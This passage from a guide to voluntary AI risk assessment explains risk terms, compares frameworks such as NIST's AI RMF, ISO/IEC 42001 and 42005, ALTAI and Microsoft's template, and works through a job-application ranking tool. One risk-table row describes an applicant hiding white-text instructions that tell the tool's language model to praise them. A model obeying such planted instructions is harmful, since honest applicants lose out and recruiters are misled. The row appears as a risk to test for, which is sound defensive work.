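# Voluntary risk assessment of AI products: what it covers, how it is done and whether it changes outcomes

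## What a voluntary AI risk assessment is

A voluntary AI risk assessment is a structured review of how an AI product could harm people, which a company carries out without being legally required to. The company that builds the product usually does the review itself, starting before release and revisiting it when the product changes. The review should end in a decision to release the product, fix something first, or drop it. The method and most of its vocabulary come from product safety, where engineers assessed machines and household appliances this way long before companies sold chatbots.

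### Harm, risk and what remains

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, define the basic terms in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. An electric kettle can illustrate these terms.

**Harm** is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. If boiling water scalds someone's hand, the scald is the harm and the water is the hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. For AI products, the European Union also counts damage to fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Without that addition, an assessment of hiring software would cover little, because such software rarely injures anyone.

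**Risk** combines the probability that a harm occurs with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC count exposure to the hazard, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm, as parts of the probability. The same kettle therefore poses a higher risk in a home with a toddler than in an office, because a toddler can pull the cord and is slow to get out of the way. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk in almost the same words as ISO/IEC. Neither text explains how to combine probability and severity. Some assessors multiply a probability score by a severity score, while others place each risk on a grid. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) breaks severity into three factors from the United Nations' principles on business and human rights: how grave the harm is, how many people it could reach, and whether anyone could put it right.

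**Residual risk** is the risk left after safeguards. An automatic switch stops the kettle from boiling dry and a locking lid slows a spill, but steam from the spout can still burn someone. Some risk always remains, which is why ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is *not tolerable*. They advise people who write standards to use "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", in case readers take "safety" as a promise that no risk remains.

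**Acceptability criteria** are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding which residual risks are low enough to release the product. A kettle maker might decide that the handle must stay below a certain temperature after a full boil, and that no single broken part may leave the heating element on. The maker should write these criteria down before testing, because a limit chosen afterwards tends to be set to fit the results. For AI, a draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires companies to set objective criteria but does not specify acceptable levels of risk, so two companies could both follow it and release products with quite different levels of risk.

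### An example: a tool that ranks job applications

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that scores job applications against the job description and ranks them. A language model, the kind of AI that generates text, then writes a short summary of each one. Under the EU AI Act, the software company is the *provider* because it puts the system on the market under its own name, and the employer is the *deployer* because it uses the system in its work.

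The users are recruiters and hiring managers. The people affected are mainly the applicants, who did not choose the tool and may not know it exists. The tool is used after applications arrive and before the shortlist is made. Suppose 400 people apply for one post. The recruiter opens the ranked list, reads the summaries near the top, looks at perhaps 30 applications in full and passes eight names to the hiring manager, who interviews them and decides. Formally, a human made every decision, but the ranking determined the outcome for the 370 people whose applications nobody opened.

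The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples to help companies work out how the Act applies to them, describes a ranking tool very like this one. Recruiters can override its scores, but the scores are a primary input to the decision, and the tool could rank lower or exclude candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities. The Commission therefore classes it as *high-risk*, the category subject to the Act's main product requirements. Keeping a recruiter involved does not by itself change that, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* on the Commission's draft guidelines. A system that only organises information from CVs into a searchable database is not high-risk.

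The summaries add a risk that a plain ranking does not have, because the language model may leave out a qualification or invent a gap in someone's employment. A recruiter who reads only the summary cannot detect the error.

### Whose risk

The tool also poses risks to the company that sells it. A rejected applicant might sue, a large customer might leave, or a newspaper might run a story. Many documents called risk assessments mix these risks with the risk of harm to applicants. For example, the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists reputational risk to the organisation alongside bias and privacy among the things to look for in a risk assessment.

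Mixing risks to the organisation with risks to individuals causes trouble when somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the US standards agency NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, but acknowledges that residual risk directly affects users and communities. The organisation therefore decides how much risk to accept, even though other people bear much of it. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a briefing from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect individuals. The CEN-CENELEC draft focuses on individuals and states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

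The distinction would matter less if harm to others eventually came back to the company as fines, lawsuits or lost sales. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested this using company filings with the US securities regulator. Registered companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal liability for misstatements. The study sorted 1,901 incidents in which an AI system had caused harm by type of risk. In half of them, the company involved had not named that type of risk in its filings before the incident or in the next filing after it.

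Whether the filings covered a risk depended heavily on who was harmed. They named the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as damage to the supply of news or to democratic processes. Two incidents in November 2024 at Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the gap. Alphabet's filings already covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings did not cover that type of risk before or after the incident.

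The share of incidents missed depends partly on how finely the risks are sorted. It falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as a match. Securities filings are also not risk assessments. Companies write them for investors and may have internal documents that cover what the filings omit. Still, a careful document that carries legal liability can describe a company's AI risks and leave out most of a class of harm to other people. Hearing that a company has "assessed its AI risks" therefore tells a reader little unless the reader knows whether those are risks to the company or to other people.

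In an assessment of the ranking tool, the wording of an entry can determine whether it describes a risk to the company or a risk to people. "A rejected applicant brings a discrimination claim" is a risk to the company, while "The tool ranks qualified applicants with disabilities too low" is a risk to people. If applicants have no way of finding out how the tool treated them, the risk to the company shrinks but the risk to people stays the same.

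### Five activities that get confused

Risk assessment has four close relatives, and people in the field use the names loosely. The table gives the usual meaning of each.

| Activity | Who does it | When | Against what criteria | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The provider, sometimes with outside help | From early design, repeated after changes | Acceptability criteria the provider sets | A list of rated risks and a judgement on each |
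| Impact assessment | The provider or the deployer | Usually before use, then updated | Effects on rights, equality, the environment and similar concerns | An account of who would gain or lose, and how |
| Audit | An internal or external auditor | Mostly after the product is in use | A standard, policy or law fixed beforehand | Findings and recommendations |
| Assurance | The provider, the deployer or an outside firm | Throughout the product's life | Good practice, for the product and for how its makers built it | A report on how far trust in the product is justified |
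| Conformity assessment | The provider or an independent body | Before sale or use | Legal requirements | A demonstration that the product meets them, or does not |

Conformity assessment differs most from risk assessment. A risk assessment is open-ended. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021), a UK government body, describes it as depending on judgement about which risks to consider at all, and does not strictly require the assessor to be independent. A conformity assessment uses a fixed list of requirements, which under the EU AI Act are the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) sets out two routes, one internal and one through a third party. Someone checking the ranking tool for conformity would ask whether it keeps the logs the Act calls for, while a risk assessor might ask whether it marks down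 people who took years off to raise children, even if no rule mentions career breaks.

Impact assessment overlaps with risk assessment so much that the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit treats it as a form of risk assessment. It comes from public policy and social science and tends to start from people and their circumstances, whereas a risk assessment starts from the product and its faults. That makes impact assessment better at catching harm from a product that works as designed. For example, if every large employer in a town buys the same ranking tool, an applicant it scores low may get no interviews anywhere, even though no component has failed. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a European Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers that rates likelihood and severity on four levels, separately for each right. The method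 uses no numeric scores and does not average across rights, so a good result on privacy cannot cancel a bad one on discrimination.

The distinction between audit and assurance is the most contested. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows it from accounting. They define an audit as a check of what a system does, mostly after deployment, to find failures to comply. Assurance also examines the process behind the system, continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve it. It can include an audit. An auditor of the ranking tool might compare how often men and women reached last year's shortlists. An assurance team would want that figure too, but would also interview the developers and recruiters and find out who chose the training data. Kim and colleagues' assurance process ends with a report that grades the whole system on four levels,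 one of which is for cases where the assessors did not get enough access to judge.

Other authors use these terms differently. The UK government uses "assurance" as an umbrella term for nearly everything in the table, including risk assessment, and its later *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats auditing as one specialism within assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for inspecting the companies with the most advanced models, uses "levels of assurance" to mean how confident an auditor is in the conclusions. A buyer who receives an "AI assurance report" should therefore check what work was done before relying on the title.

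*AI assurance* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, points out that identifying and assessing risks does not by itself ensure that anyone avoids them. It argues for combining assessment with audit and outside oversight.

### How voluntary is voluntary

Voluntary AI risk assessments range from those a company freely chooses to do to those that are close to obligatory. Assessments that follow NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a general method for managing AI risks, are freely chosen. The framework is "intended for voluntary use", and a company that follows only half of it breaks no rule.

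A public pledge is slightly more binding because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it does, and the company's reputation suffers if they notice a breach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that AI companies' own commitments, as well as regulations, now call for rigorous identification and assessment of risks.

A customer can also make an assessment a condition of purchase. If a large employer refuses to buy the ranking tool without one, the assessment is still legally voluntary, but a vendor who declines loses the sale. A small vendor with a few big clients may worry more about that than about a distant regulator. The UK government sees a similar pressure in foreign trade, where British firms have to demonstrate risk management in ways that trading partners understand.

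Voluntary standards come closest to being compulsory when following them brings a legal advantage. A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities presume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, no other tool for complying with the Act carries this benefit. A provider who doesn't follow the standard must prove compliance some other way. The CEN-CENELEC draft is intended to provide this presumption but does not do so yet.

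The Act's high-risk requirements for uses such as recruitment were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Until then, a vendor who assesses the ranking tool along the Act's lines does so before the Act requires it, though laws on discrimination and data protection already apply.

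### The steps

The company first chooses a framework, which is a published method for doing the assessment. It then describes who will use the product, whom it affects, what it is for and how people might predictably misuse it. Next, it sets criteria for acceptable risk, lists the hazards, tests the product and estimates each risk. If a risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. ISO/IEC calls for repeating this until the risk is tolerable. Finally, the company judges all the remaining risks together, decides whether to release the product and keeps collecting reports from real use. Any of these reports may lead it to revisit the list of hazards.

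## Choosing a framework and what each one covers

Choosing a framework mostly means choosing what to examine. Some frameworks cover how a whole organisation handles AI, and others cover a single product. Developers of the most capable AI models also have their own frameworks, which cover the worst harms those models could cause. The vendor of the ranking tool could follow several of these at once, but if it chose poorly, it would learn almost nothing about how the tool treats applicants.

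### Frameworks for an organisation

NIST developed its AI Risk Management Framework over 18 months with more than 240 organisations and published version 1.0 in January 2023. The part that companies apply, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. These contain 72 numbered subcategories, each describing a result that the company must decide how to reach. Govern applies to the whole company, while a company can apply the other three to one product at a time.

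Govern covers policies and responsibilities. Under Govern 1.3, for example, the company needs a procedure for deciding how much risk management a product should get, based on how much risk the company tolerates. The vendor's procedure might require a full assessment for anything that affects who gets a job, but only a one-page form for a tool that finds free meeting rooms.

Map covers the product's context. Under Map 1.1, the company writes down what the product is for, who will use it and where, which laws apply, and how it could help or harm people. A complete entry for the ranking tool would list applicants as well as recruiters, and the discrimination law of every country where the vendor sells it. NIST expects a company that has finished Map to know enough to make a first decision about whether to build the product.

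Measure covers testing and other evidence. Measure 2.11 requires the company to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but it doesn't specify a metric or sample size. The vendor could compare how often men and women reach the top 30, or run the same applications twice with only the names changed, and either test would satisfy the wording. Measure 1.1 also requires the company to document the risks that it will not or cannot measure. For this tool, one of those might be the treatment of applicants with disabilities, since many applications don't mention a disability and the vendor would have little data.

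Manage covers decisions. Under Manage 1.1, the company determines whether the product achieves its purpose and whether to proceed. Under Manage 2.1, it considers workable alternatives without AI, such as, for a recruiter, a form with fixed questions that two people score by hand.

The language model that writes the summaries probably comes from another company. That company may update the model, which could change the summaries even if the vendor has not changed its own code. Under Manage 3.2, the vendor monitors a bought-in model as part of normal maintenance. The vendor could also use NIST's July 2024 supplement on the risks particular to generative AI for the summaries.

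NIST states that the subcategories are not a checklist, and that a company may choose which ones to use and take them in any order. A vendor who claims to "follow the NIST framework" may have worked through all 72 subcategories or only a dozen. A buyer should ask which ones the vendor used and ask to see the documents.

NIST is also revising the framework, according to its website. A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) records that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The heading of Govern 3 names workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, so it is an obvious candidate for rewriting. Measure 2.11 uses none of those words and may well remain. Until the new version appears, a company can use version 1.0 and should record that it did.

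ISO/IEC 42001 focuses more on the organisation. It sets requirements for a *management system*, ISO's term for the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs some part of its work. Many factories have a management system for quality, and this standard applies the same idea to AI. Someone assessing the vendor against it would check who is responsible for AI risks, whether staff follow the procedures and whether senior management looks at the results. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets the standard.

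The introduction to a companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), lists 42001 among the standards that call for attention to individuals and societies, but a 42001 audit examines how the company works. If a vendor has a sound procedure for assessing products and a team applies it lazily to the ranking tool, the auditors might sample a different product and never find the problem. A certificate shows that the company has a system for dealing with AI risks, so an employer who wants to know whether this tool marks down older applicants still has to ask about the tool.

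### Frameworks for a single product

The companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on assessing a single AI system. It covers effects on individuals, groups and societies, which partly addresses the complaint that international standards mainly protect an organisation's objectives. Companies that build, supply or only use an AI system can all apply it.

Much of the guidance concerns when to assess and who takes part. The final ISO/IEC draft from January 2025 lists changes that should prompt a company to consider a reassessment, including new kinds of user, new data, a change in performance and a move into a new country or sector. The reassessment should come before the change. If the vendor of the ranking tool had tested it on applications for office jobs, the vendor would revisit the assessment before selling the tool to a buyer that hires nurses. The draft also suggests consulting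 people outside the engineering team, such as sales staff, lawyers and labour representatives.

The resulting document describes the system, its data, its models, where people will use it, everyone it affects, and the harms and benefits to each, including those from failures and misuse. The standard also contains a classified list of harms and benefits and a template to fill in, according to its British edition, BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence (AI). AI system impact assessment* (2025). Because 42005 is guidance, its provisions use "should" and a company can leave any of them out. A company can also reserve full assessments for "high-risk" systems and decide for itself which systems those are. The vendor could in principle define "high-risk" to exclude the ranking tool, although the EU AI Act would classify the same tool as high-risk.

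Europe has an older and simpler self-assessment questionnaire, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of advisers appointed by the European Commission. Its questions cover seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The group's free web version also covers systems that an organisation buys, so an employer could fill it in before buying the ranking tool.

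One of the questions on unfair bias begins "Did you establish a strategy or a set of procedures" and mentions both the input data and the design of the algorithm. The next begins "Did you consider diversity" and concerns the people represented in the data. These questions are useful prompts for a team that has never thought about bias, but they are easy to answer with a yes. A vendor with a written bias procedure can truthfully say yes to the first question even if the procedure has never found any bias, and the answer would not show how the tool ranks women. The group warned in its 2019 pilot version that completing the list is no evidence of legal compliance.

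Microsoft's form requires more writing from a team. Microsoft (2022) published its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*, which its own teams had to complete before development began, so that other companies could see and reuse it. For each intended use, the team lists the people involved and the possible benefits and harms to each. Some of the questions are plain and rather good. For example, the team names the people who will base decisions on the system's output, and then answers "Who will decisions be made about?" A later item reads "Explain how each demographic group might be affected."

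Recruiters use the ranking tool to make decisions about applicants. A vendor who writes this down has at least recorded that the tool affects applicants. The team also describes predictable failures, including false positives and false negatives. For this tool, a false negative is a good candidate ranked near the bottom of the list. Employment is one of the triggers for what Microsoft calls a *Sensitive Use*, which the team must report to a central office for further review.

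An accurate answer to another item on the form can mislead. The team picks one of five descriptions of the role of humans, and the one with the most human control reads "People will make decisions based on output provided by the system". The vendor could honestly choose that description, but the form has nowhere to record the 370 applications that nobody opened.

A guide that Microsoft (2022) published with the template helps with some of this. Teams using it write down what the system's outputs are supposed to represent. The guide gives the example of photographs of smiles, which are poor evidence of emotion because emotion is an internal state. Similarly, the ranking tool's score is supposed to represent how well someone would do the job, but it may come closer to measuring how much an application resembles the job description.

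The template requires only answers, and the tests are set out in the rulebook behind it, the *Responsible AI Standard*. Microsoft (2022) released the second version of the standard at the same time as the template. Its Goal F2 covers systems that affect who gets opportunities in employment, among other fields. The team first identifies the demographic groups that may be at risk, including combinations such as older women. It then sets the largest difference it will accept between the rates at which those groups get the opportunity, and tests the system against that figure. If the difference is too large, the team reconsiders the design, and if some of it remains, the team documents any factors that justify it and tells customers. Goal F2 does not itself block the release of a product that misses its target, though the review of Sensitive Uses can add requirements.

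Two other goals in the Standard apply to this tool. Under Goal F3, the team checks outputs that describe people, such as the summaries, for stereotypes and for groups the system demeans or leaves out. Under Goal A5, the team tests whether the people responsible for overseeing a system can do so in realistic conditions. For the ranking tool, the team might give recruiters a ranked list with a strong candidate planted in 200th place and see whether anyone finds that candidate. This test would do more to expose the problem of unread applications than the box on the form.

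Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, so the 2022 documents are now a published example and may differ from what its teams follow today. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* gives as one reason that a one-off assessment works less well for newer products, which combine several models with outside tools and carry out chains of actions, than for older products, which had one model and a defined use. The ranking tool is still close to the older type, but the 2022 form will fit it less well if the vendor later lets it email rejections and book interviews by itself.

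### Frameworks for the most capable models

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish safety frameworks that cover a much narrower set of harms. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, covers capabilities that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. An update in early 2026 described how the company also tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system.

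Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks of the same type. These typically cover the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. They usually set capability thresholds, and if tests show that a model has reached one, the developer must put stronger safeguards in place before going further. This is quite strict compared with a questionnaire, because the developer has to test the model and commit in advance to how it will respond to the result.

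These frameworks mostly leave out ordinary product harms because they don't threaten national security. Examples are a summary that invents a two-year gap in someone's career and a score that drops when the applicant went to a women's college. The developer may deal with these harms elsewhere. Microsoft's rewritten Standard has core requirements for every model, platform and application, and adds more for particular cases, including frontier models, so the frontier framework supplements the ordinary rules.

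A frontier framework would require almost nothing of the ranking tool's vendor, because the vendor has not built a frontier model. The risk is that the vendor relies too heavily on a report from its language model supplier that the model passed frontier safety tests. Such a report is reassuring about weapons and cyberattacks, but it is not evidence about the tool's summaries.

### The frameworks side by side

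| Framework | Object assessed | Harms covered | Tests or only answers | Pass mark | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | An organisation and its AI systems | Harm to people, organisations, society and the environment | Tests, with the method left open | None; the company sets its own tolerance | Optional; internal experts who did not build the system are enough |
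| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | The organisation's AI risks, including effects on people | Procedures and records | Requirements for the management system, but no limit on a product's risk | Yes, if the company seeks certification |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | One AI system or part of one | Harms (and benefits) to individuals, groups and societies | Mainly documented answers, as guidance | None; the company sets thresholds | Not required |
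| High-Level Expert Group on AI, ALTAI | One AI system | Failures under seven headings, from oversight to the environment | Answers | None | No |
| Microsoft template and 2022 Standard | One AI system, use by use | Unfair treatment, failures, misuse and other harm to people | Answers in the template, tests in the Standard | Targets that the team sets | No; reviewers are internal |
| Frontier safety frameworks, such as Microsoft's | The most capable models | Large-scale misuse, loss of control and similar severe risks | Tests of what the model can do | Usually thresholds that the developer sets | Sometimes; Microsoft engages third-party evaluators |

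The column on outside checks is important because most of these frameworks allow the people who want to sell the product to be the only ones who judge it. Microsoft's template ends with a sign-off in which a reviewer confirms that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise within the team". That statement only describes how the team filled in the form, so a reviewer could sign it while thinking the product is too risky to build, although Microsoft's Standard separately requires the reviewers' approval.

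### How much risk is acceptable

None of the frameworks gives a figure for how much risk to accept in a product like the ranking tool. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". The company documents its own tolerance under Map 1.5 and shows under Measure 2.6 that the remaining risk does not exceed that tolerance, so a company that tolerates a lot of risk will pass easily. ISO/IEC 42005 treats the organisation's risk appetite as one factor in the assessment, and frontier developers set their own thresholds.

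Microsoft's Goal F2 comes closest to a rule, and a small calculation shows how much it still leaves to the team. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and equally many of each are well qualified. The tool puts 18 men and 12 women in the top 30, which the recruiter reads. The rate is 9% for men and 6% for women:

- The absolute difference is 9 − 6 = 3 percentage points.
- The relative difference is 3 ÷ 9, so a woman's chance of having her application read is a third lower than a man's.

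The Standard lets the team state its maximum as either an absolute or a relative difference. With the same tool and the same applicants, a team that chose five percentage points has met its target, while a team that chose a relative difference of 20% has missed it by a wide margin, though both have followed the Standard. The absolute maximum is especially easy to meet here because so few applicants of either sex reach the top 30 that even a large relative disadvantage amounts to only a few percentage points.

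NIST had a decent reason to leave the figure open. It wrote its framework for every industry, and no single limit could suit both a hiring tool and a device that controls an insulin pump. It tells companies to follow their sector's criteria where these exist and otherwise to define a "reasonable" tolerance. But the company that defines the tolerance also earns money when the product ships. NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not resolved how to specify a tolerance, which may well be the case for many new AI products.

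Whichever of these frameworks the vendor adopts, it still has to do the hardest part itself. Before it sees the test results, it has to write down a limit for the ranking tool and say whether that limit is absolute or relative. An outsider can judge whether the limit was reasonable only if the vendor discloses it together with the result.

### Which one to choose

The Microsoft template is probably the best starting point for a vendor with 15 employees whose only product is the ranking tool. It is free, comes with a guide that includes a worked example, and gets the team thinking about applicants within the first few pages. The vendor should also borrow Goal F2, because without a test the form only records what the team believes. Microsoft wrote these documents for a company where teams report difficult cases to a central office. A firm of 15 has nobody in that role, but someone outside could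 take it on, perhaps a customer's equality officer or an employment lawyer.

ALTAI takes less effort and is enough for a first afternoon's discussion, or for an employer preparing questions for a vendor. It dates from 2020, before vendors routinely built text-generating models into office software, so the small firm would have to add its own questions about the summaries. DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* notes that organisations may add elements as they see fit. The firm would do better to use the NIST framework to find things it has missed. For example, Measure 3.3 calls for a way for affected people to report problems and appeal against outcomes, and a small vendor that deals only with employers might not think to offer this to applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a lot of administration for one product, and makes sense mainly if a big customer insists on a certificate.

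A large vendor, by contrast, has to keep its assessments consistent across hundreds of teams. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release, and more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses. No company can do that many by relying on the judgement of individual staff. It needs fixed roles, an inventory of its AI systems and a way to separate risky products from harmless ones, which a management system under 42001 or NIST's Govern function provides. Microsoft organises its process around NIST's four functions and adds a separate release review. The large vendor would still need a product-level method such as 42005 for the ranking tool. A particular risk for a large vendor is that its organisation-level paperwork looks so thorough that nobody checks what happened to the applicants.

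A frontier lab should have a frontier safety framework, because none of the general frameworks has a specific test for whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But such a lab usually sells everyday products too. If it offered employers its own ranking tool, it would need to run the same tests of the tool's effects on applicants as the firm with 15 employees.

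## Describing the product and listing what could go wrong

Once the vendor of the ranking tool has chosen a framework, it describes the product and the people who use it or are affected by it, then lists the ways the product could harm them. The list matters because the vendor will test only for harms it has thought of.

### Describing the product

The description starts with the *intended purpose*, the use for which the provider designs and describes the product. For the ranking tool, the vendor might write: "The tool suggests which applications a recruiter should read first. It handles applications in English for office jobs in the UK and Ireland. Recruiters should not use it to reject anyone whose application they have not read." The vendor can use these limits to decide what to test, and a buyer can see from them where the tests stop applying. The advertising has to match the limits,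 because if the vendor promises on its website to cut screening time by 90%, employers will buy the tool so that they can leave most applications unread.

The vendor next lists *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes predictable. This doesn't require bad intentions. For example, a recruiter with 400 applications and one free afternoon will probably reject everyone below a certain rank. To find such cases, the vendor can consider what each group of people who interact with the tool might do if they were in a hurry, had a similar task but no other software for it, or could gain by cheating, as applicants obviously could. Misuse that the vendor's terms of service ban still belongs on the list, because the ban is only a safeguard and a fairly weak one.

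The vendor then lists the users and everyone else the tool affects. Teams tend to list only the obvious people. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025; RAI stands for responsible AI) gives the example of a film recommendation system. Its developers think of viewers but may forget film producers, whose income depends on whether the system shows their films. For the ranking tool, the vendor might forget an employer's existing staff, who are affected if a manager runs their old applications through it, and referees, whose phone numbers may reach the language model's supplier. The vendor should also divide applicants into groups that the tool might treat differently, such as people with disabilities, parents returning to work and people with foreign qualifications.

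### Writing each risk as a chain

Each entry on the list should run from a cause, through a situation in which that cause affects somebody, to a harm. Here are two entries about the same problem:

- Vague: "The tool may be biased against women."
- Usable: "Past hiring decisions taught the score to favour unbroken careers. A woman who spent four years raising children applies for an accounting job, and the tool ranks her 150th of 400. The recruiter reads only the top 30, so she loses her chance of an interview."

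Few people would dispute the vague entry, but it is too general to be much use. With the usable one, an engineer can add a four-year employment break to a set of applications and see how far each one falls in the ranking. The vendor can also identify ways to prevent the harm, such as changing the training data, stopping the score from using employment dates, or having recruiters read a sample of applications from further down the list.

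*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) argues that a risk entry should at minimum state the situation and context in which a harm might occur. Otherwise one entry can cover many harms that differ in severity and likelihood, so nobody can sensibly rate it. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) gave a similar rule to teams listing the risks of a companion chatbot. "Mental health" was too vague for a developer to act on, but "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was specific enough to suggest a safeguard.

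A first list for the ranking tool might contain these eight entries:

| Cause | Situation | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decisions taught the score to favour unbroken careers | A parent returns to work after four years and ranks 150th | The applicant loses the chance of an interview, and this happens to women more often than men |
| The score drops for spelling mistakes | A dyslexic applicant applies for a bookkeeping job that involves little writing | The applicant loses the chance of an interview because of a disability |
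| The language model leaves a professional licence out of a summary | The recruiter reads only the summary and rejects the applicant | A qualified person misses the job and never learns why |
| The language model includes health details in a summary | An applicant explained a career gap by mentioning cancer treatment, and the hiring manager reads this first | The applicant loses privacy and perhaps the job |
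| The tool lets recruiters reject applications in bulk | A recruiter short of time rejects everyone below 30th place | 370 people lose their chance without anyone reading their applications |
| The tool accepts any CV, including those of current staff | A manager uses the scores to choose whom to make redundant | Employees lose their jobs over a score that has nothing to do with their performance |
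| The language model follows instructions hidden in an application | An applicant adds white text telling it to praise the candidate | Honest applicants lose interviews to the one who cheated |
| The tool scores people the same way for every customer | All the large employers in a town use it | A person with a low score gets no interviews anywhere nearby |

Most of these chains of events end with someone not getting an interview, but the vendor should list them separately because they need different remedies. Retraining the scoring model to ignore career breaks would not fix a summary that leaves out a licence. The entries on bulk rejection, redundancies and hidden text all describe foreseeable misuse.

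### What developers tend to leave out

Developers who write down risks seem to write mostly about faults and little about misuse. The best evidence comes from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Each model can have a *model card*, where the developer describes the model, its uses and its limits. In July 2024, Rao and colleagues collected all 461,181 cards on the platform and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics.

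Only 14% of the cards, or 64,116, had a risk section, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. About 85% of the sections gave no substantive information about risk, and nearly 53,000 still contained the template's placeholder text. The share of cards with a risk section had fallen slightly from 17% in an October 2022 snapshot. The researchers suspect that many newer models are adapted from older ones and that their developers reuse the original text.

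The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract risks from the 9,668 cards with real content and sort them into seven categories. They found 37,401 mentions of risks, which they reduced to a catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks by removing duplicates and merging similar entries. They then compared all 37,401 mentions with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems.

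| Category | Share of risks developers named | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | Under 1% | 2% |

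Developers underrepresented malicious use more than any other type of risk. It made up about 22% of incidents but only 4% of the risks they named. Most of these incidents were fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In one, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Researchers came closer to the incident share, with malicious use making up 17% of the risks in a large collection of academic and industry frameworks.

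Even when developers come close to naming such a misuse, they may not describe it. For one text-to-video model, the catalogue lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", which is a capability and a selling point. The entry leaves out who would use the faces, against whom, and what would happen to that person.

The comparison applies only partly to product assessments, because the writer of a model card may not know which products will use the model, whereas the vendor of the ranking tool knows that recruiters will use the tool on applicants. The study also excluded companies' internal records, which probably contain the more careful assessments.

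The incident figures have a different weakness, because they come from news reports that contributors send in. A fake video of a politician makes the news, but an applicant whom a tool wrongly ranked 150th probably never finds out. Malicious use may therefore make up less than 22% of all the harm AI causes. The developers' 4% is also somewhat noisy, because the count includes copied text, so the contents of a widely copied card are counted many times. In one check, GPT-4o's sorting agreed with human labels 83% of the time, and many of the disagreements involved malicious use.

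The gap between 4% and 22% is too wide for sorting errors alone to explain, but it doesn't measure how much misuse a typical product team overlooks. Vendors can still use it as a reminder to check their own lists for deliberate misuse. If a list of twenty risks includes none, the team should look for some.

### The Grok images

Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photos of real people into sexualised images. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts from the week after 25 December 2025. According to a summary of Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". About 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, as estimated by Google's Gemini model.

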